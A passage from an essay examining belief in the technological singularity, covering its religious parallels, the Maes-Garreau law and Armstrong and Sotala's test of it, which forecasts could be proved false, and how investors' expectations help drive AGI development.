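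Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that both groups think the outcome is certain. The ancient writers thought God had fixed it in advance, while Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution. Both men also expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them accurately enough. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied "Not yet", as Fisher and Severini recount. In Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, Geraci calls the movement "a genuine religious tradition", with its own sacred books and with practices meant to keep believers alive until they can upload their minds.

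The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn draws the comparison from her own life. She had attended Bible school and had already lost her faith when a bartender gave her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2009, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *All the Eternal Questions*. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, she says she became obsessed with transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

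Fisher and Severini credit O'Gieblyn with showing that Kurzweil's ideas resemble those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, and may partly descend from them. Teilhard, who died in 1955, believed that evolution was drawing human minds together towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, so Teilhard's ideas could plausibly have reached Kurzweil through Huxley and the transhumanists.

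The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper that the drive to build AGI comes from a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They call the group TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. It covers people who disagree about a lot. Kurzweil expects superintelligent machines to respect humanity, while Yudkowsky, who founded much of the rationalist movement, fears that they will kill everyone.

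Some writers still interpret the belief as religious. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) draws on Geraci to describe a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology repairs a broken world, extends the life of the body and finally frees the mind from the body.

### Does the likeness count against the belief?

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began in a single extremely dense state. Some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded too much like Genesis, but later measurements supported it.

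The likeness to a faith is by far the strongest for uploading minds, reviving the dead and turning most of the matter in the universe into computers, which Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up. The argument for early AGI doesn't use any of these ideas, so someone can accept his date of 2029 and still expect a normal lifespan.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, defends the idea similarly. He reduces it to acceleration, superintelligence and a break in history, and complains that critics often attack the plots of films instead. The physicist Eric Chaisson does address the idea, and he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think that this step will matter more than earlier ones in the evolution of the universe. Calling either view a cult wouldn't help settle that disagreement. Eden's defense is weaker for the version in which people merge with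 machines, because he says merging would overcome disease, aging, hunger and most other sources of misery, which is very close to what Geraci means by a heavenly new world.

Kurzweil sounds most religious when he writes about purpose. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity our "destiny" and describing the spread of order as the meaning of technological change. Records of computer prices could not show that the universe has a purpose. But Kurzweil calculates his predicted dates from the cost of computing, so he could drop the idea of purpose without changing them.

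The likeness does give a reason to put less weight on how many people believe in the singularity. Geraci thinks Western audiences were receptive because Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world had prepared them for it. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. People there gave robots a religious meaning without expecting the present world to end. Comparing two cultures can't prove what caused the difference, but if Geraci is right, the idea would have become popular in the West whether or not it was true.

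### Comfort and the Maes-Garreau claim

Kurzweil's father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, describes Kurzweil's plan to bring his father back. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects tiny robots to collect DNA from the grave and memories from the brains of people who knew his father. He then expects an AI to build a convincing copy from the DNA, the memories and the contents of the boxes. He has already given his father's writings to a language model and chatted with it. Becker concludes that the real aim of the singularity is to abolish death.

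If people believe in the singularity for comfort, they should expect it early enough to benefit from it. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the writer who redrew Kurzweil's milestone chart for earlier dates, proposed that forecasters place the singularity just within their own lifetimes. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which implies that the dates people predict for human-level AI should cluster around their own expected dates of death. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. They could estimate the forecaster's date of death for 55 of the 95, and only 12 of those 55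 predictions (22%) fell within five years of it. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected deaths, nine or ten would have been that close by chance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false.

The test is good evidence against Kelly's law as he stated it, but weaker evidence against the idea that people believe for comfort. A 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years can hope to live long enough to be saved by it, yet this prediction counts against Kelly's law because the predicted date is decades before the forecaster's likely death. A better test would compare people of different ages. If the wish to survive determines the dates people predict, 70-year-olds should expect a much shorter wait than 30-year-olds.

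Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a different suspicion, that AI always seems to be about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work seem important but can't be proved wrong during their career. Another is that people who expect AI in two hundred years rarely publish a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala call the evidence weak, and the best-known recent forecasts don't fit the pattern. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027, for example, is close enough that it could soon be proved wrong.

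Kurzweil fits the Maes-Garreau law better than most. He was 51 in 1999, when he chose 2029 for human-level AI, and an average American man of that age could expect to live until about 2026. He told an audience in 2024 that after 2029, people who look after their health will gain more than a year of life expectancy every year. But he doesn't strictly need the singularity to come early, because he plans to leave instructions for future machines to rebuild him from his belongings and his frozen body if he dies too soon.

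A motive may explain why someone holds a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is wrong. Kurzweil published his curve and his estimate of the brain's capacity, and anyone can check them without knowing about his father. Motives matter more when a forecaster offers only a feeling, as some in Armstrong and Sotala's collection did. Motives can also favour a late date, since someone whose job is at risk from AI might find one comforting. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton thinks the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI is largely temperament, and that he attributes his own worries to being "mildly depressed".

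### What would count against the belief?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend restating any claim about AI in a form that events could prove false. They warn that the restated claim is often weaker than the original seemed. Restating claims this way is easy for some claims about the singularity and very hard for others.

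| Claim | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing follows Kurzweil's 2001 curve | Chips far below the projected level | Even Google's TPU v6e was about 110 times too low in 2025 |
| AGI arrives by 2029 | No AGI at the end of 2029 | Three years left |
| The singularity arrives by 2045 | Unclear, because there is no agreed sign that it has happened | Nineteen years left |
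| A new paradigm always arrives in time | A long stall in computing | No long stall yet, and no agreement on how long is too long |
| AI that does AI research causes an explosion | AI takes over the research but progress doesn't speed up | METR has begun to measure this |

Adherents differ widely in how they treat such tests. Yudkowsky gave up his 1996 forecast for 2021 long before the date arrived. Vinge set a window that ends in 2030, and later wrote about what the world would look like if the singularity never came. Kurzweil accepted a public test in his bet with Kapor. But in 2024, when hardware had fallen far behind his curve, he said that progress was on schedule. He has also scored his own predictions much more generously than independent judges have. Armstrong and colleagues think his poor self-assessment casts some doubt on his later predictions.

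The hardest claim to test is that growth will continue through any obstacle. If the price of computing stopped falling for ten years, an adherent could say that the next paradigm was late. Price-performance that used to double every two years would by then have missed five doublings, a factor of 32. No stall could refute the claim unless adherents set a limit in advance, for example that price-performance will at least double in every five-year period until 2045.

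Claiming that a singularity will happen one day, without giving a date, has the same problem, because there is always more time for it to come true. Adherents may still be right, but this is a good reason to ask them for dates.

### Strong and weak believers

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is mostly about history and how technology changes, and much less about technical facts. In their view, anyone who forecasts the long-term effects of AI has to answer three questions, and science can't prove any of the answers:

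- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it was?
- How much of the past should a forecast rely on?
- Will innovations remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear?

Much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came from research by Modis, who thinks the data show the middle of an S-curve rather than the exponential Kurzweil sees. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. The middle of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so each man's answer depends on what he assumes about technology in general.

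Fisher and Severini think people who expect AI to transform society have a lot to prove, especially strong believers, who claim to be certain. Arithmetic supports asking more of strong believers. Someone who is 99% sure of a conclusion that needs three premises must be about 99.7% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, while someone who thinks the conclusion 60% likely needs to be only about 84% sure of each.

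Weak believers may still depend on strong ones without realizing it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents to his own survey with Müller came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. The experts he relied on may therefore have been repeating Kurzweil's conclusions.

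Strong believers can reply, as Vinge did, that competition will force people to build superhuman AI if it's possible, though this doesn't show that it is possible. Weak believers can reply that they don't need certainty, because even a 20% chance of AGI within ten years is a good reason to prepare for it. Skeptics like Modis can reply that all growth eventually levels off, but they still have to say when the growth in question will do so.

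The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini count among the strong skeptics, limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years, which avoids the errors of long extrapolations. But a government that builds power stations or reforms pensions has to forecast the decades after that, even if its forecast is that little will change.

Fisher and Severini's analysis fits a forecast of AGI in 2045 much better than one for 2027. They go too far when they list exponential progress among the things people must believe in order to expect AGI soon, because someone who thinks AGI is nearly finished need only expect a few more years of ordinary progress. A forecast of when a machine will be able to do a researcher's job also does not depend on whether the machine is truly intelligent. And since their paper came out in January 2025, METR has started to measure whether AI speeds up AI research,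 which makes part of their question about bottlenecks a technical one.

### How expectations help to produce AGI

Fisher and Severini also argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. An investor who expects AGI within ten years will pay more for a share of a company that might build it, and talented researchers will be more eager to work there. The company can then buy more chips and improve its models faster. Rival companies and governments see the improvement, worry about coming second and spend more themselves. This progress then shows up in the trends that people cite as evidence that AGI is near.

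Spending accounts for most of the growth in the computation used to train AI. If developers had never increased their budgets or training times, this computation would have doubled about every two and a half years since 2010 instead of every five to six months.

Some important decisions can be traced to people who believed in a singularity. Google helped fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008 to bring together entrepreneurs interested in fast-moving technologies. In 2012 Google's co-founder Larry Page personally invited Kurzweil to join the company as a director of engineering, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Legg, who got his early AGI date from Kurzweil's work, co-founded DeepMind. In a 2023 post on Twitter, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.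 Yudkowsky had been warning that AGI could be catastrophic, so belief in a singularity can speed up AGI development even when the believer fears the result.

It's much harder to say how big the overall effect has been. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson calls Kurzweil's version of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed", but he might have made the same investments without it. Companies also buy chips because customers pay for AI products, and an investor can see those sales without any opinion about the singularity.

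The chip industry has a longer history of this kind of feedback. Becker writes that Moore's law "was a decision" by the industry's executives, and that carrying it out took careful planning and enormous amounts of money. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps of the technology they would need in each future year, so their suppliers knew what to have ready and when. Any company that planned for slower progress risked falling behind. Moore's prediction had become a target, and the industry met it partly because each company expected the others to meet it.

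Having a target didn't keep every part of the trend going. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who sits on Intel's board, told Becker that the number of transistors in the most advanced systems was still doubling about every two years, but that the cost per transistor had risen in the most recent generations. Kurzweil's argument depends more on falling costs than on any other part of Moore's law, and by this measure costs have stopped falling.

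Armstrong and colleagues tested how much Moore's law depends on circumstances by imagining alternative histories. They found it hard to think of a reliable way to break the trend so long as modern civilization survived, though the trend might need a free market. It is therefore fairly robust, but only while people have a reason to keep paying for it. The record for human speed is an example of how a trend can stall without such a reason. It rose enormously from the first steam trains to May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on the way back from the Moon. Governments then lost interest in paying for such journeys, and the record stood for more than half a century.

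A trend that depends on people's expectations is still real. A chip works just as well if the investor who paid for it was too optimistic, and the validity of an AI's mathematical proof doesn't depend on what its developers believe about the future.

But belief can't make something possible. In 1986, for example, the engineer Eric Drexler described self-replicating molecular machines, called assemblers, that could build almost anything. Many adherents were enthusiastic, and Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that such devices would be making almost any physical product in the 2020s. Nobody has built one, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that they couldn't work because chemical reactions need more than pushing molecules together.

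Because of this feedback, someone who cites rising investment and improving models as two separate signs that AGI is near is partly counting the same evidence twice. The feedback can also reverse. If 2029 passes without AGI, some investors may give up, and forecasts for the 2030s that assume growing budgets will then be too early as well. Expecting AGI soon could also delay it, if enough people are frightened by the prospect and support the common limits that Altman wants.
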